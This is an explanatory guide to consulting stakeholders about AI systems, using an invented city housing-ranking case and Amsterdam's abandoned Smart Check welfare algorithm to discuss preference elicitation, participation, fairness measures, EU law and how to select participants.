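# Consulting stakeholders about what an AI system should do: methods and pitfalls

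## What stakeholders are asked, and what their answers can mean

Before an organisation builds or changes an AI system, it can ask the people who will use, pay for, run or be affected by the system what it should do. Public bodies, companies and researchers ask through interviews, surveys, workshops, votes and citizens' panels. Software engineers call this *elicitation*. In *Requirements Engineering*, an overview of the field from 2000, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook prefer that word to "capture", which suggests that the requirements already exist and can be collected by asking the right questions. Often they don't exist yet. Some people have thought for years about what a hospital or a housing office owes them, but others give an answer even though they first considered the question when an interviewer asked it.

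### A housing office considers a ranking system

In an invented city, the housing office lets about 900 flats a year, and about 6,000 households are waiting for one. A household applies by filling in a form about its income, its current home, its members and their health. Housing officers read the forms, award points under the city council's rules, and offer each empty flat to one of the households with the most points. The office is now considering software that would use the forms and other city records to rank the applicants for each flat. The office's director decides whether to buy the software, and the council decides which rules it would apply.

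In this invented city, national law determines who may apply for a flat, and the budget determines how many flats there are. The other questions are open: whether to rank applicants by software at all; which facts count (years of waiting, overcrowding, illness, children, danger at home) and how heavily; which records the software may read; when an officer may depart from its ranking; and what an applicant may learn about her place and how she can contest it.

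Real systems come close to this. Homeless services in the United States and Canada already rank people for scarce places, and *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) found that research on the algorithms tends to move from predicting risk to allocating homes without addressing what counts as a harm, which risks should come first, and for which services. Researchers have begun to put such questions to different groups. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) consulted caseworkers and people without homes, while *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) consulted policymakers.

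### The three questions

The office can ask what the system should aim at and be required to do, what ethical problems people see in it, and how the office should handle those problems. Putting all these questions into one questionnaire would work badly, as an invented answer to each can show.

When asked about aims, an applicant says that families living in one room should come before people who have waited longest. The office cannot act on this until it knows whether she would put such a family ahead of someone who has waited two years, or ten. An interviewer could ask her to be more specific, but it is easier to show her pairs of applicants who differ in crowding and waiting time and ask who should get the flat. Hundreds of people can do the same task, and the office can count the results.

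Asked about ethical problems, a woman says that she has never told any official about her partner's violence, so the city's records will show her as safely housed and the software will rank her low. Nobody could have included this problem in a prepared list without already knowing about it. Learning of it takes an open conversation with someone she has reason to trust. One case is enough to reveal the fault, so it matters little how many others say the same. Interviews have revealed real faults of this kind. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* describes a database in which one person stood for a whole family. Frontline workers told researchers that they struggled to justify giving a family several bedrooms, because the database held nothing about the other members.

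Asked about handling, a tenant proposes letting officers move an applicant up the list as long as the office publishes how often they do it. This discretion may favour applicants who argue well, and the tenant may not know how many cases an officer sees in a day. To give advice worth following, he needs the relevant facts, and he needs to hear from an officer and from an applicant who would move down the list. He therefore needs a discussion before he answers, which neither comparing a pair of profiles nor a private interview provides.

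### Stakeholders, values, requirements

Nuseibeh and Easterbrook define stakeholders as the people and organisations that stand to gain or lose from a system's success or failure. An international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), has a similarly broad definition that includes anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in the system. But it defines requirements elicitation as finding and documenting the needs of customers and end users. On a narrow reading, the housing office could satisfy that definition without speaking to any applicants, because the office buys the software and its officers use it.

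A distinction from value sensitive design, an approach to building technology around what people care about, closes the gap. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, separate *direct stakeholders*, who interact with a system, from *indirect stakeholders*, who rarely or never do but feel its effects. The officers are direct stakeholders of the ranking software. An applicant's children are indirect ones. The term *affected non-user* is stricter, and covers someone whose life the system touches but who never operates it. (An applicant who types her details into the online form is a borderline case: she operates the form and has no hand on the ranking.)

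Friedman and colleagues define a *value* as "what is important to people in their lives", with an emphasis on ethics and morality. A *preference* is narrower, a ranking of one option over another, and asking why someone holds it is one way to find the value behind it. In *Elicitation of situated values*, Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues (2011) give the example of someone who wants to work from home. Asked why, she says she wants flexibility, and asked why that matters, she says she wants to govern herself, so the underlying value is autonomy. They also warn against treating a value as one more goal of the software, because violating a value can be wrong in itself, while missing a goal is not.

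A *concern* is a harm or wrong that a stakeholder thinks the system may cause, and a *recommendation* is advice on what to do about it, including advice not to build the system. A *requirement* states what the system must or must not do, precisely enough for someone to check. Suppose an applicant values privacy. She would rather answer a question about her health than let the office read her medical file (a preference), because a neighbour works there and might see the diagnosis (a concern). She suggests that the office ask her doctor for a yes or no instead (a recommendation). An engineer then writes the requirement "The system must not store any diagnosis." Each step loses something, and a programmer can test only the last one. Writing requirements down is also useful before testing. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that explicit requirements let stakeholders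 and developers examine choices that would otherwise depend on how someone interprets the task while building.

### Preferences people hold and preferences they form while answering

A housing applicant who has waited six years may firmly believe that waiting time should count, and she will give the same answer if asked again next month or in different words. A passer-by might be asked whether a pensioner with a bad heart who lives on the fourth floor should come before a family of five living in two rooms. He has probably never compared the two cases. He will choose one, and he may mean it, but he will have formed the preference while answering.

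The best evidence that people do this comes from gambling. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews a line of experiments that includes one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players saw two bets. The safe one gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. On average the bets are worth exactly the same:

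(11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 chips

(2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips

When players had to choose one bet, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% put the higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. Slovic favours the explanation that a question about price draws attention to the sums of money, while a choice draws it to the chances of winning. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the finding and worked through thirteen objections, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and few public consultations have any of those.

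This evidence comes from bets rather than decisions about flats, and the effect varies. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were dinners and cinema passes. Still, if the housing office asks the same people to score applicants out of 100 and to choose between them two at a time, the two methods may produce different rankings.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this research to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They sort answers into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers to oblige. A constructed preference gives some information about what the person weighs, but changes with the context. A measurement artifact comes from a flaw in the question, as when one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. A genuine preference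 stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts what they do. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. A result can therefore depend heavily on people who might answer differently if asked again. This does not prove that the remaining raters were right, since a person torn between two good reasons also wavers.

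Asking a question again will not catch every problem with the answers. A resident who always reads "housing need" as "has waited a long time" will give the same answer each time, even though the office meant something else.

A newly formed preference can still have value. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, observe that nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so people have to work out specific preferences from more basic values. It may therefore be wiser to ask people about those values and help them work out their preferences. But values also shift with the situation. Pommeranz and colleagues describe systems that monitor nursing home residents, where an elderly person who values privacy may give up some of it to be safe after a fall. A quick open question also gets only what comes to mind first. *What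 Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses how 1,500 people in 75 countries described the AI behaviour they wanted, describes their short answers as "top of mind" preferences.

A stable preference can also mislead. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, describes surveys in poor American neighbourhoods that repeatedly found mothers most wanted "tot-lots", small playgrounds for young children. Most of the women did not know what else was possible and assumed that a small request had the best chance. Arnstein suggests that they might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was an option. Without that information, they could have given the same answer every month for a year.

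*Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws on feminist and critical race scholarship to argue that, under lasting inequality, people's preferences about work, risk or speaking up for themselves partly reflect who has had power over them. Officials could misuse this argument to ignore preferences by declaring them distorted. Telling people what the options are before asking what they prefer carries less of that risk.

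### The traditions behind the methods

Methods for consulting stakeholders come from several fields, which make different assumptions about how fully formed people's wishes are before they are asked. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) surveys nine of these fields, five of which matter most here.

Requirements engineers work from a system's purpose down to statements about its behaviour that are precise enough to check. They also draw on the idea from psychology that experts know a good deal they cannot put into words. A housing officer who says that she goes strictly by the points, for example, may also be using judgement that she cannot describe.

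Participatory design grew out of workplace labour organising. Designers and people without technical training meet in workshops, where they tell stories, act out roles and build rough prototypes together. Participants can suggest options that no expert had proposed. Value sensitive design, which dates from the mid-1990s, also seeks out people who are affected by the system but never use it. It combines philosophical work on what a value means, research with the people concerned, and study of the technology itself. Designers who use it are expected to state their own values and give reasons for leaving any group out.

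Social choice theory provides mathematical methods for combining many people's rankings into one result. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies it by treating an AI system as a function that takes in stakeholders' stated preferences about its output, so that each output can be evaluated by how well it respects those preferences. Technical experts usually choose the options that people rank. Deliberation theory developed in response to this kind of aggregation. Its proponents hold that people learn and change their minds, so a small group, often a random sample of the population, should hear evidence and weigh competing arguments before giving a view.

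### From consulting people to letting them decide

After using any of these methods, an official can still do what she had already planned. Sherry Arnstein, a former chief adviser on citizen participation in the US government's Model Cities programme, wrote about this problem in her 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation". The article reproduces a French student poster that conjugates the verb "to participate" but ends with "they profit". Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs, each giving citizens more power over the outcome than the one below.

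| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials seat people on rubber-stamp committees to win their support | Non-participation |
| 2. Therapy | Officials set out to cure the participants instead of the problem | Non-participation |
| 3. Informing | Officials tell citizens things, with no channel back | Tokenism |
| 4. Consultation | Officials invite opinions and promise nothing about their use | Tokenism |
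| 5. Placation | Some citizens may advise, and officials judge the advice | Tokenism |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens negotiate and make trade-offs with officials | Citizen power |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats where decisions fall | Citizen power |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens manage the programme themselves | Citizen power |

In her view, consultation alone is a sham because nobody has to take the answers into account. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked a mostly hostile crowd for a show of hands on each part of a funding proposal, such as whether they favoured a health clinic. An observer compared it to asking who favours motherhood. The housing office would make the same mistake if it asked residents whether the ranking should be fair.

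Arnstein's own examples are more favourable to consultation than her overall judgment of it. Local shopkeepers in Denver were overcharging poor residents, and planners assumed the residents needed lessons in how to shop. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. Planners and residents then agreed to replace the lessons with new credit institutions. Although the residents had no veto, what they said changed the plan. Arnstein concedes that the ladder is a simplification, that in real life it might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc.

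Delgado and colleagues apply a four-position scale to four aspects of participation: why people take part, what is open to their input, who is involved and what form the participation takes. At one end, designers *consult* stakeholders, for instance by having them rank policies. Designers *include* stakeholders by letting them deliberate about options that someone else has defined, and *collaborate* with them when stakeholders help create the candidate designs. At the far end, stakeholders *own* the project, shaping the procedure as well as deciding the outcome. Most of the 80 AI projects in their review were near the consulting end. Unlike many of the critics they cite, Delgado and colleagues do not assume that ownership is the right goal for every project.

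Stakeholders' control over a project can also change over time. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site argues that stakeholders should be involved throughout an AI system's lifecycle, because after launch control often returns to whoever built or commissioned the system, even when communities had a large part in designing it.

The hypothetical housing office is consulting residents, because residents give their views and then the director and the council decide. It would be collaborating if applicants and tenants drafted several sets of ranking rules and the council had to pick one. Applicants and tenants would own the project only if they ran the inquiry themselves and could refuse the software.

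## Deciding what the consultation may change

Applicants and tenants can refuse software only before the office buys it. Planning a consultation therefore starts with listing the decisions that are still open, before anyone chooses participants or writes a question. Delgado and colleagues call this asking what is on the table. The list covers everything from whether to build or buy the system at all to the wording on a screen, and records who will make each decision and when.

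The invented housing office hopes to start using its software in October 2027. Its list might look like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Deadline | Cost of changing it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to rank applicants by software | Director | 1 March | Paying to leave a contract |
| Which facts count, and how heavily | Council | 15 May | A new council vote |
| Which city records the software may read | Director | 15 May | Rebuilding and retesting the model |
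| Which errors to test for, and in which groups | Council | 15 May | Retesting |
| When an officer may depart from the ranking | Director | 1 July | New instructions and training |
| What an applicant can learn about her place, and how she contests it | Director | 1 August | New letters and web pages |

Someone who joins the consultation in July can still improve the letter an applicant receives, but has little influence over the purchase. If the office holds its only meeting that month and asks residents what they think of the system, many of them will comment on whether to buy it, which the office decided in March.

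The table leaves out who may apply and how many flats there are, because the office cannot change either. Participants need to hear this at the start. Many will still want to talk about the shortage of flats, with good reason, because no way of ranking applicants will add flats. The office can pass those comments to the council, as long as it doesn't pretend that the consultation will resolve the shortage.

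The office also has to say how it will respond to recommendations. For most, it can promise to publish, by a fixed date, whether it accepts each one and why. Advice to drop the project needs a separate rule, because nobody can accept it in part. Improving the software doesn't answer residents who said not to buy it. The invented director could promise that, if most of the people consulted advise against buying, she will not sign a contract until the council has debated their advice in public. She and the council would still make the decision, so this would remain consultation on Arnstein's ladder, but they could no longer ignore the advice quietly.

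A project team may object that this invites people to refuse a system they have never seen work. That is true, and a trial sometimes changes minds. If a ministry or a law has already settled that there will be a system, the office should leave out the first row and tell participants that it has done so. A consultation about letters and appeals alone is still worth holding. Problems arise when the list isn't written down, and participants think everything is open to change while the team thinks only the details are.

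### What projects usually leave open

All 80 projects in Delgado and colleagues' review of research papers brought in stakeholders to shape the user interface, but only eight did so to shape the system's scope and purpose. Only eight let stakeholders influence the model itself, for instance by choosing which facts it used or the score at which it flagged a case, and none let them rule out using AI.

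The last figure cannot show how often people get the chance to refuse, because the reviewers only included papers that described the design of an AI system, and a project that participants had stopped at the outset would seldom have produced such a paper. This selection does less to explain the other figures, or why most of the contact was so brief. Of the 68 projects that gathered preferences or values through surveys, interviews and similar methods, 57 engaged people only once. Twelve of the papers' authors told the reviewers why. They lacked time and money, and their managers or funders had often decided whether to use AI before any participant was involved. One said that "participatory" often meant two hours, and argued that this was better than nothing.

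Companies seldom seem to involve stakeholders in order to give them power over decisions. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), Kallina, Bohné and Singh read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International, to find out why they recommend involving stakeholders. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted involvement to shift decision-making power towards the people affected. The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Only 11% of those surveyed gave handing agency to affected people as a reason for involving anyone. Far more wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) or make the product easier to use (48%).

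Their choice of whom to ask followed from this. While 28% of the practitioners said their system affected the general public, 4% had involved the public. For affected non-users the figures were 32% and 11%. So at most about one in seven practitioners whose system affected the public had involved the public (4 ÷ 28), and at most about one in three of those whose system affected non-users had involved them. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. But only about five of the 130 practitioners had involved the public, and with so few, a test could detect only a very large difference.

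Most of this involvement also came late. The most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and usability (41%), and both require something already built. Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement happened in the later stages. None had worked out a system's objective with its users or the people it affected. Management usually set the objective, and three interviewees used outside views to check whether it was worth pursuing. One interviewee described pressure to get "the answers that we want".

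The sample has clear limits. Of the 130 practitioners, 99 came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the researchers had to take their word that they worked on AI. Most of the 130 were men, and most were based in the UK. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about it, and practice elsewhere may be worse. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study based on interviews with nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts, had similar results. It found scattered projects that gave participants no power to decide. With samples this small and sympathetic, the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern.

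### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted the people affected by a planned welfare algorithm in good time, and they rejected it. The city's welfare department began designing the algorithm, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), in 2019. When someone applies for welfare benefits, a caseworker decides whether the application looks doubtful enough to send to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications above a certain score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, Smart Check only advised, and employees checked each flag and made the final decision.

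The city described the project in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024). Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* investigated it and published their findings in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

In the autumn of 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The team explained the system's purpose, data, bias analysis and effect on staff, and took questions. The members deliberated and then gave formal advice. This was good practice compared with the projects that Kallina and colleagues heard about, because the team consulted people whom the system would screen, and did so about a year and a half before the pilot.

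Two more meetings failed to convince the members, and in March 2022 they advised the city that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of possible fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

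The team acted on part of this advice. It reduced the number of variables, removed those that might lead to discrimination, including age, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It then continued the project. Openresearch.amsterdam lists the changes but doesn't explain why the team rejected the advice to stop. The Participation Council took no further part in the project.

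The city did have reasons. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more of the faulty applications, and they projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 residents spared debt collection. When the team later checked the caseworkers' own decisions, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people, so leaving things alone was not neutral either. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the Participation Council would never have supported the idea because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefit system. (He joined the team after the council had given its advice.)

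Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council and a campaigner for women on welfare since the 1970s, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always told the city so. She and other advocates wanted officials to deal with living costs, the paperwork that recipients have to file whenever anything changes, and the distrust they met at the welfare office. The team had been comparing the software with caseworkers, but these advocates were comparing it with other things the city could do for welfare recipients, so a better bias score was unlikely to persuade them.

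It is debatable whether a 15-member advisory body should be able to stop a project like this. It represented the people the software would screen, but a city also answers to its other residents. Elected politicians could have weighed its advice in 2022, but city councillors first heard of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. By then the city had been working on the system for years. It later estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

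### Two accounts of the pilot

In the first full test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the team gave some past cases in the training data more weight and others less, and in further tests the gap almost disappeared. The model also scored 20% better than caseworkers on accuracy. The city began using it on real applications in spring 2023, and by the end of the summer the model had processed nearly 1,600.

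According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation and produced fewer false positives (applications flagged without cause), while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center article reports that the model flagged more applicants than before and was no better than a caseworker at identifying those who needed a closer look. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the journalists' method, reports that the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also reports that the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, the reverse of the first test.

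The journalists' version is better supported. Lighthouse published its code and the totals it worked from, while the city's account gives no figures for the pilot. The journalists also offer a likely cause for the extra flags. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off score was probably too low for ordinary applications.

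Lighthouse's evidence has gaps too. Privacy law kept the individual records inside the city, so city staff ran the tests for the journalists and could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. Any claim that the model did better or worse than people is also questionable. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with. According to both accounts, the project ended because the city could not show that the model treated people equally.

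Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had expected this. He argued that correcting the data for one group at a time could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone easily noticing. In early November 2023 he recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped it because he could not be certain of preventing discrimination. On 17 April 2024 the city council agreed.

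Van der Vliet was right about the risk, but it is hard to say how much the Participation Council influenced the decision to stop the project. Its advice clearly led to the removal of the variables. That did not eliminate the bias, since the model wrongly flagged women more often even though gender was not among its 15 facts. The alderman stopped the project twenty months after the advice, once he had seen the pilot results and heard from de Zwart. He later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

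Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, complained that the city had gone back to a process with biases of its own. He has a point, and it suggests that the list of open decisions should include what will happen if the answer is no. In the invented city, the officers would go on awarding points by hand. Residents should see what is known about the mistakes officers make, so they can compare the software with the process it would replace.

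### Which errors count as unfair

One row of the housing office's table, on which errors to test for and in which groups, looks like a matter for technicians. Lighthouse's figures for the first Smart Check model show why it isn't:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
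| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags against them were more often mistakes (13.70 ÷ 34.58, or about 39.6%). A better model cannot be expected to remove this conflict. When the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, a model that makes mistakes cannot in general give both groups equal results on every measure.

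The city chose the second measure because a wrongful investigation harms the person investigated, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. The reason is sensible, but it is a judgement about which harm matters most, and recipients who had been investigated might have had a view on that.

The choice of which groups to check for bias also matters. The city corrected the data only for nationality, and its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. Lighthouse did look at this, and found that the first model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that correcting for nationality widened the gap. Before anyone ran a test, the city could have asked stakeholders which groups to check. IJmker thought that questions such as "What is bias?" belonged to politicians, so the housing office's table assigns this row to the council.

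### What the law requires

European law obliges public bodies to assess the effects of some AI systems, but it says much less about asking the people affected. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, a category that would probably include software for allocating social housing. Under Article 27, whose original text stands on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, a public body must assess such a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment has to describe:

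- how the body will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee it
- what the body will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The body then sends the results to the authority that supervises the market. An official could complete all six parts without talking to any applicants.

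Consultation appears only in a recital. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, and they do not create duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page states that bodies carrying out the assessment "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, including representatives of groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil society organisations.

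Secondary accounts sometimes overstate what the Act requires. Kallina and colleagues cite a line in it that promotes stakeholders' participation in design, and present it as an example of the general requirements that AI regulation imposes. The line comes from Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, which the authorities are to encourage but no company has to adopt.

An amending regulation, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed Article 27 until 2 December 2027 for systems like the housing one. A system already in use by then falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The changes to Article 27 let a public body reuse parts of its data protection assessment but add no duty to consult.

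The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, goes further. Since May 2018, it has required organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment when they plan to process personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives on the intended processing. This duty is weak. The organisation itself judges in the first instance whether asking is appropriate, and the article lets it protect commercial interests, public interests and security. It does not have to follow people's views, and the article doesn't oblige it to reply to them. Because the duty concerns data processing, it clearly covers whether the housing office may read medical records, but less clearly covers how many points an illness should earn.

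National law can be more demanding. Article 47 of the Dutch Participation Act, a welfare law, requires municipalities to make rules for involving the people who depend on it. Amsterdam cited this article in its decision to abolish the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), the advisory council that replaced it has at most twelve seats, and clients or representatives of their organisations hold at least six. An office planning a consultation should therefore look at housing and welfare law as well as the AI Act.

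Suppose the invented city is in the EU and starts to use its software in October 2027, as planned, two months before Article 27 applies. If the software's design did not change significantly, the office could delay the fundamental rights assessment until August 2030, by which time it would have let about 2,500 flats with the software's help. The GDPR would apply from the first day, but the deadlines in the table and the promise to debate a refusal in public would bind the office only because it had chosen to make them.

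## Choosing and reaching the people to ask

The GDPR largely lets the housing office decide whom to ask. The office can't talk to all 6,000 waiting households, and those households are only some of the people its software would affect.

### Mapping who is affected

The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025), which came out of work with the UK Ministry of Justice, gives project teams a list of questions for this. Which groups will the system affect most? Whose rights are at stake? Who has the most power, and who has the least? In the invented city, the answers might look like this:

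| Group | How strongly the software affects them | Say they already have | Where to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting applicants | Very: it helps decide when they get a home | Little: each can complain about her own case | The waiting list |
| Applicants' children | Very: they grow up in whatever home the family gets | None | Parents, schools |
| People who need a flat but never applied | Very: their need never enters the ranking | None | Shelters, advice centres |
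| Past applicants whose forms train the model | Slightly, unless their records leak | None | Old files |
| Housing officers | Moderately: they answer for its mistakes | Some, through managers and a union | The office |
| Other residents | Slightly | Some: they elect the council | The population register |
| The software supplier | Moderately: it earns money from the contract | A great deal, in contract talks | Its sales staff |

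The office should put most of its effort into the groups in the first three rows, who are strongly affected but have little say. The supplier will make its views known even without this effort.

Team members using the booklet also consider how their own schooling, income and background affect whom they notice. If nobody on the team has ever waited for a council flat, they may well forget the people who never applied for one. One easy remedy is to show the draft map to the first few interviewees and ask who is missing.

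Projects tend to consult the people closest to them. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, found that most of the 37 AI projects they examined recruited either the people who would use the system's output to make decisions or the people who supplied and labelled its data. One project built a tool for healthcare workers without consulting patients. The housing office would similarly leave out the people it serves if it asked only its officers.

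### People whose data or work goes into a system

The past applicants in the fourth row of the table are easy to overlook. They filled in forms to get a flat, and a supplier may now train a ranking model on those forms. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed people in roughly this position for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, which defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. The term only partly overlaps with "affected non-user", because an applicant's child is affected by the software but hasn't influenced it.

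The study team advertised in researchers' Slack groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums. They chose twelve volunteers, three from each of four roles: researchers, developers, activists and data workers (people who label or moderate the material used to train AI). Each volunteer talked on Zoom for about an hour and received $25.

Ajmani and colleagues interpret the interviews through three ideals, which they arrange like the rungs of Arnstein's ladder. *Informedness* means having enough information and understanding to decide whether to take part. *Consent* means being able to agree or refuse without coercion. *Agency* means being able to shape the outcome of taking part. They argue that each rung depends on the ones below it, and one interview illustrates this. A woman they call Katie labelled images for pay and was free to turn down any task, but did so only when a batch of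 border-crossing photographs made her wonder what the labels were for.

They also describe three archetypes. The *reluctant data contributor* would withdraw her data if she knew it was being used and had the choice. One volunteer moderator did know, but could withdraw only by leaving an online community she cared about. The *unsupported activist*, often a former data worker like Katie, campaigns for other people's rights with her own time and energy. The *well-intentioned practitioner* can explain a study to its participants but cannot reach everyone whose writing is in the dataset. One researcher wrote public articles for the people she couldn't reach and admitted that this could feel "hollow".

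Twelve people recruited through research and advocacy channels can't show how common this reluctance is. Half of them build or study AI for a living, which gives them more say than a past housing applicant has. Ajmani and colleagues claim only that their findings may transfer to other settings, but the moderator's complaint does seem to. If the housing office wants to train software on old forms, it could write to the people who filled them in and let them exclude their forms without losing the right to apply again.

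### Ways of selecting people

To discover concerns, the office can pick people for what they are likely to know, an approach called *purposive* selection. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* did this in an American county where software already ranks homeless people for housing. The researchers spoke to 4 county workers, 5 people from non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless. The software scores people partly on how likely they are to visit an emergency room more than four times in a year. A county worker pointed out that someone who no longer comes every week may have moved into a tent and be in worse health than before. A random sample of county residents would probably not have included anyone who knew this.

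Purposive selection misses anyone the researchers don't think of or can't reach. In this study, the researchers recruited homeless participants through county workers and service providers who already knew them. Participants complained that the software overlooks people who avoid public services out of distrust. Recruiting through those services risks overlooking the same people.

Tenants' associations, unions and charities can speak about many cases at once, and most of the recruitment that Kim and colleagues reviewed went through organisations. Kim and colleagues also interviewed five AI researchers, who all relied heavily on personal networks, partly because charities often ignored cold calls. One of the five still made such calls, because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests". Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025) adds that these organisations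 can influence who gets invited, and that they have their own funding and reputations to consider. An applicant who belongs to no organisation may be left out unless one of them notices her.

An open invitation formally excludes nobody and is a good way to find out early who will oppose a plan, but the people who come are unrepresentative. Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021), in *Still Muted*, matched 798 people who spoke at online meetings about proposed housing in Massachusetts to the voter file. The share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher among the speakers than among voters, and the share of people over 50 was 22 points higher. Only 13% of participants supported the new housing. The skew was much the same as at earlier in-person meetings, although some politicians had hoped that online meetings would bring in people who couldn't travel or find childcare. The pandemic may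 have kept tenants and young parents away, so this isn't a clean test of the online format.

If the office wants to count preferences, the cheap option is a company with an online panel of volunteers. The company fills quotas, such as a set number of women under 30, so the sample matches the population on those traits, but it may not match on others. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a 2021 study in which researchers asked 29,937 American adults the same questions. Three of the samples consisted of online volunteers, and three came from panels built by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random. The volunteer samples had quotas for age, gender, race and education, according to Enns, Goranson and colleagues. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* compares the answers with official figures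 on 28 topics and reports that the volunteer samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and the random panels by 2.6.

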